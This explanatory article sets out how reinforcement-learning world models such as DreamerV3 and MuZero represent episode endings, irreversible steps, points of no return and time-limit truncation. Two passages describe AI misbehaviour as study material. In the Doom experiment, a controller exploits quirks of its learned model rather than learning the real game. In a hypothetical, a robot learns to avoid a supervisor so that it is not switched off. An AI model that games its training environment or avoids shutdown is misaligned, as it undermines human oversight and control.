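# How learned world models represent endings, irreversibility and points of no return

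## What endings, irreversible steps and points of no return are

A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Agents use world models to compare actions before taking one, or to practise on imagined experience when real experience is slow or dangerous to collect. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, and is now used in game-playing programs, robots and agents that act through text. Such an agent needs some way to represent endings, when an episode is over, irreversible steps, which no later action can undo, and points of no return, after which failure is unavoidable. People conflate the three in everyday speech and in some of the technical literature, but they call for different behaviour. An agent whose model confuses them may enter a trap or avoid a good ending.

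*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a probability distribution. Given an action and a latent state (the list of numbers in which the model summarises the situation), the distribution covers the next latent state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost, and a variable that can mark the end of the episode. An ending is therefore one of the model's predictions, and it can be wrong like any other. Feeding the predictions back into the model step after step produces a rollout. In one common arrangement, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) learns entirely inside rollouts, so it also trains on the model's mistakes about endings. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) uses this arrangement for Atari video games.

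### A corridor, a slope and a door

In this example, a robot is in a corridor two cells long. On the left, the corridor leads to a slippery slope, also two cells long, with a pit at the bottom. On the right, a one-way door opens into a lobby, and the goal is one step past it.

The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies. At each step it takes an *action*, left or right, and the resulting move is a *transition*. On the slope, either action slides the robot down one cell. The door does not open from the lobby side. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each transition, here 10 for entering the goal, −1 for every step that begins in the pit, and 0 for everything else.

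*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its amount if it comes one step later and 81% if it comes two steps later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets the discount factor as an assumption about when the interaction ends, with 0.9 corresponding to a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from there on. From the left-hand cell, the best route takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. In the pit, the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. The pit's value V is therefore the next reward plus 0.9 times V, so V = −1 + 0.9V, which gives V = −10. The other values are calculated the same way.

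| Place | What happens there | Value under best play |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | Every action leads back to the pit, at −1 a step | −10 |
| Lower slope | The robot slides into the pit | −9 |
| Upper slope | The robot slides to the lower slope | −8.1 |
| Left-hand cell | Left leads onto the slope, right along the corridor | 8.1 |
| Right-hand cell | Right leads through the one-way door | 9 |
| Lobby | Right leads to the goal, the door behind stays shut | 10 |
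| Goal | The episode is over | 0 |

With an exact model, the choice in the left-hand cell is easy. Going right is worth 8.1, and going left is worth 0.9 × −8.1, or about −7.3.

### Five things that look alike

The goal is a *terminal state*, where the episode ends and the robot can receive no more reward. The pit is an *absorbing state*, which the robot can never leave because every action leads back to it. Murphy uses both terms for a state that leads back to itself with zero reward, because the standard mathematics cannot represent an episode that simply stops. Theorists therefore usually write an ending as such a state, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain in *Gymnasium* (2024).

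However, a loop can carry a nonzero reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) includes a puzzle with an inescapable trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes unsafe states absorbing and attaches a repeated penalty to them. In the corridor, if the model treats the pit as terminal, the pit's value rises from −10 to 0 and sliding down the slope carries no penalty.

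An *irreversible transition* is a step after which the earlier state is no longer *reachable*, meaning that no sequence of actions leads back to it. Stepping onto the slope and walking through the door are both irreversible, but the designer wants the robot to go through the door, which takes it from a state worth 9 to a state worth 10. A robot penalized heavily for every irreversible step would never leave the corridor. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether a step is safe. It is also hard to establish by trial, because that requires ruling out every possible way back. As an approximation, *Leave no Trace* (2017) treats a state as irreversible after a set number of failed attempts to return.

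The *point of no return* is the step from the left-hand cell onto the upper slope. The robot is still intact and the reward for the step is 0, but the fall is already certain. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian ahead but can no longer stop in time. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure is guaranteed within k steps whatever the controller does. The upper slope is 2-irrecoverable and the lower slope is 1-irrecoverable.

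All this presupposes a *failure set*, a list of the states that count as failure, which a person has to supply. The irrecoverable states then follow from the world's dynamics, and an agent has to work them out from its model (a later case, on latent safety filters, computes the boundary of these states for a robot). An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead can fail to recognize them. A two-step rollout to the left of the corridor ends on the lower slope without a penalty, because the pit is three steps away.

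Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that failure follows the point of no return within some fixed number of steps, H. They then prove how large the repeated penalty C has to be for the best policy always to choose a safe action where one exists:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and γ is the discount factor. For the corridor, with rewards between 0 and 10 and H = 2, the bound is about 2.35 a step. A penalty of 1 is enough in this case because the robot can collect the reward of 10 only once, while the formula allows for an agent that receives the maximum reward at every step on its way down. With a slope of twenty cells the bound would be about 72, since the guarantee requires a larger penalty the later a failure becomes apparent.

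The definition is sharp because the proof assumes a deterministic world. In the hazard tasks of *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), a typical crossing of a danger zone leaves the agent frozen and unable to reach the goal half the time. No single step into the zone makes failure certain, so a designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

*Truncation*, finally, is a stop imposed from outside the environment. Suppose the experimenter stops the episode after twenty steps, with the robot in the right-hand cell. The cell's value is still 9, because nothing about the cell has changed. Training code that records the cutoff as a real ending would set that value to 0, which Pardo and colleagues call a common mistake. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race. A driver on course to crash just past the finish line has lost nothing if the race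 really ends there, but should have kept the car under control if the experimenter merely stopped watching at that point.

Some time limits are part of the task, and the agent then needs to observe the remaining time. In the puzzle from Pardo and colleagues, jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1 and every later step gives a penalty of 1, so the best strategy is to wait until the last moment and jump. An agent that can't observe the remaining time cannot learn this, because the right moment looks the same to it as all the wrong ones.

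### Why endings are hard to learn

A robot that walks the corridor a hundred times, taking forty steps each time, records 4,000 transitions, of which at most a hundred are endings. Kim describes the "extreme sparsity" of termination events in Atari data and compensates by giving them more weight in training. Kim also selects the termination predictor for precision, meaning few false alarms, because a false ending cuts an imagined episode short. Such a predictor probably misses more of the real endings.

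A world model can predict some kinds of outcome better than others. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on the agent's own play in a text game called ScienceWorld and compared its predictions with what the game returned. The model predicted 84–86% of the next observations exactly, 98–99% of the commands that the game would reject, and 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode. A version that the researchers froze early in training predicted only about half of the steps that ended an episode.

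Rejected commands were common, making up about 30 to 50% of the agent's commands on one group of tasks, while an episode can end only once. The rarity of endings may not be the whole explanation, since some of these games end when the agent commits to the wrong object, and the task tests whether the agent can tell which object is wrong.

A poorly learned rule for when episodes end can greatly reduce an agent's performance. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024), replacing the true rule with a learned one reduced the total score from 461.8 to 232.6. On datasets from agents that had wandered to random goals, which contain few recorded endings, the score fell from 233.2 to 66.8. Earlier work in this line of research had avoided the problem by giving the agent the true rule.

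Even a fairly accurate termination predictor causes problems if the planner treats its predictions as certain. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds such a predictor to the model of a simulated humanoid, whose episodes end when anything but a foot touches the floor. If the planner cut off a rollout whenever the model predicted an ending, one false prediction early on would remove all later reward, making the estimated values fluctuate. The planner instead reduces later rewards according to the predicted probability that the episode has already ended.

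After the robot reaches the goal, it records nothing more, and the next entry in its log is the first step of a new episode. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* that the "done flag", which marks a state as terminal, reaches the agent only with the following step. They also warn that some networks with memory carry information from one episode into the next if they read several episodes as one long sequence. A learner without boundary markers could conclude that the goal leads back to the corridor.

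A learned state may also omit a fact about endings because reward never depended on it. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained networks with memory on mazes and hill walks, and measured how much information the networks' internal states held about different features of the world. Information about features that mattered for reward grew during training, and information about irrelevant features shrank. Suppose the slope is slippery only when wet, and the robot trained without any penalty for falling into the pit. Its latent state could omit the wetness and still predict every reward correctly. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a summary with enough information for the task may not have enough for safety.

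### Three sources of unsafe behaviour

When the robot ends up in the pit, the world model may not be at fault. Wang and colleagues warn that a collision can happen with an adequate model if the safety cost was wrong or if something corrupted the command on its way to the motors. They list five mechanisms for such failures, but distinguishing three is enough for endings and irreversible steps.

One possible error is a *wrong representation*. If there is a coin worth 2 on the upper slope and the model wrongly predicts that the robot can step back up, going left appears to be worth 2 + 0.81 × 8.1, or about 8.6, which is more than the 8.1 for going right. Its true value is about −5.3. This one wrong prediction reverses the choice, and better data about the slope would correct it.

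Another is a correct representation combined with a *bad objective*. Suppose there is no coin, the model is exact, and the robot gets a reward of 2 for every step it begins in the corridor. Pacing there forever is worth 20, while leaving by the door is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The robot therefore never leaves, and improving the model would not change its behavior.

The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) contains two tasks built on this dependence. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state and finish early. It should keep moving if every step gives a reward of +1, and finish at once if every step gives −1. The suite exists partly because many imitation-learning programs wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, which biases agents towards ending early or carrying on, depending on the sign of the rewards they have learned. A faulty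 program scores well when this bias happens to suit the task, so good behaviour at an ending is weak evidence that the agent represents the ending correctly.

Reckless behaviour is weak evidence that an agent has misrepresented an ending. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper that could see its remaining time, and it learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, to gain a little extra distance. The hopper had the ending right: nothing after that moment counted towards its objective, so falling carried no penalty.

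The remaining source is *correct information that does not affect the action*. A robot with an exact model and sound rewards still steps onto the slope if its planner uses rollouts of only two steps. Gao and colleagues found something similar in trained agents that have both a policy, which picks the commands, and a critic, a network that estimates value. They compared the critics' estimates for pairs of commands, one that the game accepted and one that it rejected. In two comparison methods, the critics valued the result of the accepted command higher in 65–80% of pairs, yet 37.5% and 40.2% of the commands their policies issued late in training were still rejected. In the researchers' own method, the critic favored the accepted command less often, in about 60% of pairs, but the policy had a lower rejection rate, 29.5%. A rejected command rarely ruins a game, so these figures concern wasted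 steps rather than disasters, but they show that one part of an agent can represent a distinction that another part fails to act on.

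## Dreamer: predicting the chance that an episode goes on

DreamerV3 is a general-purpose reinforcement learning program from Google DeepMind that learns its behaviour by practising inside its own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), reports results on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. One task was collecting diamonds in Minecraft, which DreamerV3 was the first program to do from scratch, without human data.

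Dreamer consists of a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that chooses actions. The world model's latent state has two parts, a memory h and a summary z of the current observation. Two small networks take this state as input. One predicts the reward, and the other, the continue predictor, predicts a flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it is over.

The actor and critic train on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. In the real environment, the actor picks actions directly, without generating rollouts first. By then, any mistake the model made about endings is already part of the policy.

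### The loss and the return

Hafner and colleagues train the predictors together, by minimizing a loss with one term for the observation x, one for the reward r and one for the continuation flag c:

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | z_t, h_t) − ln p(r_t | z_t, h_t) − ln p(c_t | z_t, h_t)

The last term is ordinary logistic regression. When the model gives a 90% chance that the episode goes on, the term is 0.11 if it does and 2.3 if it ends. In a situation that ends one time in ten, the average is lowest when the prediction is 90%, so with enough data the predictor should learn the true probability.

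The prediction enters the return, the total reward that the critic learns to expect:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}), with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

Here v is the critic's current estimate, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the return relies on that estimate versus the rest of the rollout. Because c_t multiplies everything after the current reward, only the current reward is left if c_t is 0. A reward three steps ahead counts only if all three flags before it are 1, so on average its weight shrinks with the probability that the episode lasts that long. The continue predictor therefore acts as an additional, learned discount factor that varies from state to state.

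### What a small error costs

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the episode has a 10% chance of ending at every step. The value V is the current reward plus the discounted value of carrying on, so V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 9.2. If the model predicts a 5% chance of ending instead, the same calculation gives about 16.8, and if it predicts no chance of ending, the result is 100.

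An error of five percentage points has raised the estimated value of the risky route by 83%, from 9.2 to 16.8, which can change the agent's decision. A slower route that gives a reward of 0.15 per step and never ends has a value of 15. The agent should take the slower route, but the faulty prediction leads it to choose the risky one. The opposite error distorts the estimate less, since predicting 15% instead of 10% gives 6.3, which is 31% too low.

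This error barely changes the training loss. In the example, the continuation term averages 0.325 with the correct prediction and 0.346 with the wrong one. The total loss also includes the error in reconstructing a whole image, so a developer watching the total would probably not notice a difference of 0.02.

Short rollouts only partly limit the error. With λ set to 1, a 16-step rollout with a correct critic would give a value of 13.8. But the critic learns from these inflated returns, so its estimate rises and inflates the next rollouts' returns further, until the value settles at 16.8. DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded experience, at 0.3 of the weight given to imagined rollouts, so its estimates depend partly on rewards the agent actually received.

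### Later systems with the same device

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a continuation predictor in DWELL, the system presented in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*. DWELL turns a vision-language model into both a world model and a policy. A small network estimates whether the imagined episode has ended, and DWELL multiplies all later value by one minus that network's output, as in DreamerV3.

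One of DWELL's test environments is FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. Falling into a hole carries no penalty and is bad only because it ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal. If the model didn't predict those endings, the agent would have no reason to avoid the holes. DWELL reached the goal in 51% of test episodes, against 22% for a standard method that trained the same underlying model without imagined experience. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting endings.

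Giving rare endings extra weight in training, as Kim does, distorts the probabilities that a predictor of this kind learns. If an ending occurs once in a thousand steps and each recorded ending counts 1,000 times, the predictor would put the chance of an ending at about 50%, and the value in the example above would fall from 91 to 2. A developer would have to correct the predicted probabilities before using them to scale later reward.

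In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a world model of the game Flappy Bird only to predict images, froze it, and then fitted small networks to predict rewards and endings from its internal state. A planner that scored imagined flights by predicted survival and reward passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. Planning with two other world models, with rewards and endings fitted in the same way and the same planning budget, never got past more than one pipe. An ending predictor depends on what the world model retains and how well it predicts the next state, and adding the predictor afterwards does not improve either.

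A continuation probability can also be set by a designer's rule instead of predicted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) computes it from how badly a step violates limits such as the load on a joint. A violation reduces the reward for that step and the weight of all later rewards, although the episode physically goes on. Under this rule, a constant reward for every step encourages the agent to avoid violations. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, the method reached its best match to a human gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an earlier method. The framework assumes that rewards are never negative, because an agent with only losses ahead would gain by violating limits to reduce the weight of those losses. It also offers no guarantee about any single action.

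### Why a humanoid controller truncates softly

Puppeteer, the humanoid controller from *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, builds on TD-MPC2, a program that plans with its world model before every action. Its termination predictor reads the latent state and the action, and trains on a loss of the same form as DreamerV3's continuation term:

L_Puppeteer = L_TD-MPC2 + α CE(δ̂, δ)

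CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted ending δ̂ and the recorded ending δ, and α sets how much it counts.

During training, Puppeteer has the true record, so it cuts off the value calculation completely at real endings. During planning, it has only noisy predictions, so it reduces later reward gradually, as described earlier. Suppose the estimated chance of a fall wavers between 45% and 55%. A planner that cut off every rollout when that chance passed 50% would count all later reward at one moment and none at the next. With Puppeteer's running weight, later reward counts for 55% and then 45%, so the ranking of plans changes much less.

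Soft truncation has a cost when the ending is real. If the humanoid is certain to fall and the model predicts 80%, a fifth of the reward after the fall still counts, and the model has to invent that reward because it never saw what follows an ending. (MuZero, the next case, deliberately searches past the end of a game by treating it as an absorbing state.)

Other systems use a hard cutoff. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies in imagination and gives a reward for each imagined step in which a classifier predicts that the task is solved. It stops the rollout once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, partly to keep the robot from collecting more reward after finishing. In the text-game agents of Gao and colleagues, the world model generates the next observation as text. If the text indicates success, the predicted value is 1. If it indicates that the game ended without success,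 the value is 0. Otherwise, the critic estimates the value. If the model misses an ending, the critic values a finished game as if it were still in progress.

### An agent that was safe only in its dream

An early experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed what an agent can do with a flawed model of its own death. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

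The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die in the next frame. These two predictions were enough to simulate the game, so the researchers trained a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the simulation, or "dream", by repeatedly selecting the versions that survived longest.

In the first attempts, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller made the fireball vanish by moving, but neither tactic works in the real game.

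The controller's performance depended on the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each imagined step. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread.

| Temperature | In the dream | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
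| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the dream but did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that their model represents several possible futures at each step, including one in which a monster fires. At a temperature of 0.10, the model could not switch to that future, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did.

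The death prediction may have been good, since the model correctly predicted that a player facing no fireballs would survive. The mistake was that the dream had stopped producing the states that lead to death. Testing a continuation predictor on recorded games would not reveal this kind of fault, because the recordings contain plenty of fireballs.

At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was deadlier than the game and sometimes killed the player for no visible reason, yet the controller trained in it did best in the actual game. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower but more consistently, and the researchers describe its strategy as less risky. Too many deaths in the dream hurt performance in the actual game far less than too few, at least until the dream became too hard to learn in.

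The controller also had the unusual advantage of reading the model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. DreamerV3's actor reads its model's memory too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the Doom case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Its point, that the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network, applies to any agent trained in imagination.

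DreamerV3, by contrast, keeps playing the real game while it trains. If the policy relies on the model's failure to predict an ending, the agent dies in the real game, the death enters the training data, and the model can improve. DWELL tested the value of this updating by freezing its world model after the first training. The policy trained with the frozen model kept up with the full system early on, but soon stopped improving while the full system continued to learn. This correction works in a video game, where dying wastes a few seconds, but it is much less useful for a robot on a staircase, because the agent has to go through the missed ending at least once before the model can learn about it.

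### When a time limit looks like an ending

All of this assumes that the recorded flags the continue predictor learns from are correct. If the training code makes the common mistake of recording a time limit as an ending, the model learns to predict endings that do not exist in the task.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move reduces the total reward by 1, and every episode stops after three steps. If an agent treats the time limit as an ending and can't observe the time remaining, about a third of its moves in most cells are followed by a stop. In effect, it learns a continuation probability of two-thirds. Two moves from the larger goal, the agent estimates a value of 31.3, while the true value without a time limit is 47.5. Three moves away, the estimate is 19.7 instead of 46.0. Because its estimates fall so quickly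 with distance, the agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when going to the larger one would give more total reward.

Their remedy is to change what the agent learns from the last recorded step. The target y for the value of a state, after a reward r and a move to the next state s′, becomes:

y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode

y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

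Bootstrapping means using the estimate v(s′) in place of rewards the agent has not yet seen, so the researchers call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. In the grid, the corrected agent always went for the larger goal.

The method also worked on simulated robots. The one-legged hopper had earlier learned to throw itself forward when it could observe that its time was running out. Trained with this method on episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to a target, and a new target appears each time the cube arrives, so the task never ends. An agent trained with the method on 50-step episodes reached far more targets in 1,000-step test runs than an agent trained the standard way.

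How often a learner sees false endings in a given state also depends on its behaviour. Suppose every episode stops after T steps. An agent that waits in its starting cell sees an apparent ending there at a rate of 1/T per step, while an agent that always leaves the cell never sees one there. Old records therefore go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid task with a 200-step limit, where earlier researchers had found that a larger store of past experience made learning much worse. With the remedy, the size of the store made almost no difference.

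DreamerV3 also learns from stored experience, so wrong labels could affect it in one of two ways. If the latent state carries no information about time, a 200-step limit looks like a 0.5% chance of ending at every step. That lowers the value from 100 to 67 for the agent earning 1 per step in a task that never ends. Alternatively, a model with memory might learn to count the steps and predict the stop exactly, and its policy could then become reckless just before the limit, as the hopper did.

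Gymnasium, the widely used library for training environments, now distinguishes the two kinds of stop. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not separate them clearly, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove the standard time limit from their environments to apply their method. Gymnasium still applies a time limit by default but reports stops at that limit as truncation. Towers and colleagues give the same rule for learning as Pardo and colleagues, which is to set the later value to 0 only at a real termination. Using 0 is itself an assumption about reward, which matters in the later case on AIXI. The equivalent rule for a continue predictor is to set the flag to 0 only at a real termination.

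A person switching the agent off is hard to classify as either a termination or a truncation. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step in a workshop where a supervisor stops it about once every twenty steps, and could earn the same in a back room where nobody stops it. If the log records each stop as a termination, the workshop is worth 16.8 and the back room 100, so the robot learns to stay away from the supervisor. If the log records each stop as a truncation, both rooms are worth 100 and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Pardo and colleagues consider bootstrapping valid for any early stop that does not come from the environment, which would include the supervisor's stops.

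But the log with terminations is arguably more accurate, because the robot earns nothing after the stop. In this example, the robot avoids being switched off because it predicts the consequences correctly and its objective counts only the reward it collects. If it lost 1 per step instead, the workshop would have the higher value under the same log, −16.8 against −100, and the robot would seek out the supervisor.

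## MuZero: searching past the end of the game

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no continuation predictor like DreamerV3's, and its planning doesn't stop at the end of a game. It still plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a superhuman level. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it without giving it the rules of any game (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

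MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, plans with a simulator built on the game's rules, which updates the board after each imagined move, lists the legal moves, and detects when the game is over. MuZero replaces this simulator with a learned model. The real game still supplies the legal moves in the current position, and a program outside MuZero stops requesting moves when the real game ends, but the games MuZero imagines have no end.

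### Three networks and a search tree

MuZero's representation network turns recent observations, such as the last eight boards in Go, into a latent state. The dynamics network takes a latent state and a candidate move, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which here is a probability for each move. With o for observations, a for moves, s for latent states, r for rewards, p for policies and v for values:

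s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

Training doesn't require the latent state to resemble a board, only to support good predictions of policy, value and reward.

Before each real move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined positions by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation moves down the tree from the current position, picking the move with the highest score at every step. The score combines the move's average value so far with a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the networks evaluate it, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and is more likely to play the moves that the simulations chose most often.

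When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it stops there and uses the simulator's result. MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game, and it always uses the value the network predicts.

If a move wins at once and ten simulations pass through it, AlphaZero averages ten results of 1, while MuZero averages ten predictions, nine of which could be for positions after the win. If three of those nine had drifted to 0 and the other predictions were still 1, the winning move would average 0.7 and rank below a promising move at 0.8. MuZero's play therefore depends on its predicted values staying the same after the game ends.

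### Training on moves that nobody played

Schrittwieser and colleagues keep the model's predicted values steady past the end of a game by treating terminal states as absorbing states during training. The training program picks a position from a stored game, runs the model forward five steps, and compares the predictions with targets. If fewer than five moves remain, some steps fall after the last move, and the stored game has no targets for them.

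For board games, MuZero's value target is the final outcome: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers write that the network should "always predict the same value" past the end of the game. Training omits reward predictions because only the outcome counts.

*Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, reposted by the GitHub user ipsec, uses a different convention. It describes a later variant that also learns from stored games, with settings for Atari. The table applies both conventions to a game in which the last move earns a reward of 1, starting two moves before the end. It shows everything from the winner's side, without discounting.

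| Step | Position | Value target, board games | Value target, pseudocode | Reward target, pseudocode | Policy target, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two moves left | 1 | 1 | Not used | Search result |
| 1 | One move left | 1 | 1 | 0 | Search result |
| 2 | Game just over | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 3 | One move past the end | 1 | 0 | None | None |
| 4 | Two moves past the end | 1 | 0 | None | None |
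| 5 | Three moves past the end | 1 | 0 | None | None |

In the pseudocode, value means reward still to come, as in the corridor example, so it falls to 0 once the agent has collected the final reward. In the board-game version, value means the result of the game, which doesn't change when play stops. Either convention gives the winning move a total of 1, but mixing them would cause errors. With a value of 0 after the end and no reward prediction, a win would look like a draw. (The next case, AIXI, includes a proof that two encodings of an ending are equivalent.)

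The pseudocode also provides no moves after the game ends, though the dynamics network needs one at every step. As written, the code stops comparing predictions with targets once the recorded moves run out, so the last three rows of the table would have no effect. To teach the model that every move leads back to the same state, a programmer has to supply invented moves.

### Turning latent states back into boards

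In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder to find out what its latent states contain. The decoder is a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the latent state. They used the open-source framework from *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) to train one model for each of five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Adding the decoder made little overall difference to playing strength.

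In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones, and the first to get five in a row wins. When the researchers decoded the positions in one of MuZero's Gomoku search trees, legal positions produced accurate boards. Positions after the end of the game were blurry, but so was a position in which the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. The blur therefore marks unfamiliar positions in general and doesn't show that the model detected an ending.

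In one imagined line, the search continues after Black has won, and White also completes five in a row. Without the move history, the board could be mistaken for a win for White, but the predicted value barely changes and still favours Black. Positions deeper in the tree have values even more favourable to Black than a legal position in the same tree.

Guei and colleagues then counted positions past the end of the game in search trees of different sizes. The share of these positions grew as the real game approached its last move, especially within the final five moves, and as the number of simulations increased, up to 1,600. They explain that few valid continuations are left near the end, so more of the simulations go past it.

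To test how long the model's predicted values match a game's outcome after the game ends, researchers took 500 Gomoku games from late in training. They ran the model forward from each opening position through every move of the game, and then for another 100 steps. The predicted values continued to match the real outcome for about ten steps past the end. Training could not have taught this directly, because it never ran the model forward more than five steps. The test was also demanding because the latent state had already passed through the dynamics network once for every move of the game, typically 30 to 40 times.

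Guei and colleagues conclude that the model passes the outcome along correctly from step to step. It is also possible that the dynamics network barely responds to kinds of moves it never saw in real games, so the old value carries over. White's late five in a row fits both explanations. Illegal moves in undecided positions would be a better test. If the value stayed just as steady there, that would support the second explanation.

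Under either explanation, MuZero retains information about who won without using any representation that the game has ended. The decoder reconstructed only the stones and whose turn it was, so the latent state may still encode that the game is over. But no network outputs this information, and the search never checks for it.

### Larger searches

A large search can go deeper than ten steps. In Go and Gomoku, a tree of 400 simulations has an average depth of about 15 moves, so with three moves left in the game, a line of that depth runs twelve moves past the end. Even so, MuZero played both games better with more simulations. Guei and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to averaging. In Go, the error in values averaged over 15 or 30 steps was much smaller than the error in single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

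In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, while Pong scores did not change with the size of the search. Guei and colleagues suggest that value errors accumulated over long rollouts, and they don't link the decline to endings. Their decoded screens show other faults in the Atari models, such as a missing ball in Breakout and blurred ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found that performance across 57 Atari games stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly.

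### Putting the ending back

Some programmers have given MuZero-style systems an explicit ending. In the master's thesis *MooZi*, Wang (2022) objects that searching past the end wastes simulations and averages in values that no real experience supports. MooZi adds a dummy move to the game and trains the policy to choose it whenever the game is over. After the dummy move, the model should predict zero value and zero reward.

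This gives the policy something to learn in a region where the pseudocode has no policy target. The policy directs the search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate the more a way of playing differs from the one that produced its training data. During ordinary play, the policy limits the effect of these errors by steering the search towards moves where the model is more accurate. Without a target past the end of the game, the policy isn't trained to do this there.

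Wang tested MooZi on a small version of Breakthrough, a board game in which the first player to reach the opponent's home row wins. Early in training, the search trees were full of positions that matched no legal state of the game. In a tree from a well-trained model, the search followed the game to a win for Black, predicted the reward to within 1%, and chose the dummy move at every position after that. Most of the tree lay beyond the five steps used in training. This single tree, chosen as an illustration, shows that a model can learn the ending this way, but not how reliably.

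Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.algorithms.mcts_models* (2020) offers a more direct solution, an optional output that predicts whether the game is over, trained in the same way as DreamerV3's continue predictor. The code can also ignore all steps after a time limit, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the time limit as an ending. The MuZero Unplugged pseudocode stops Atari games after 27,000 moves and sets the later value to 0, as it would after a real ending. This mistake hardly matters in games that long, because it adds one false ending in 27,000 moves, while the discount already takes 0.3% off later reward at every step.

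### When the outcome is enough

Board games suit MuZero's method because the last move settles the result permanently and an outside program signals when the game is over. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so if searching past the end weakened its play, the effect was too small to keep it from reaching AlphaZero's level.

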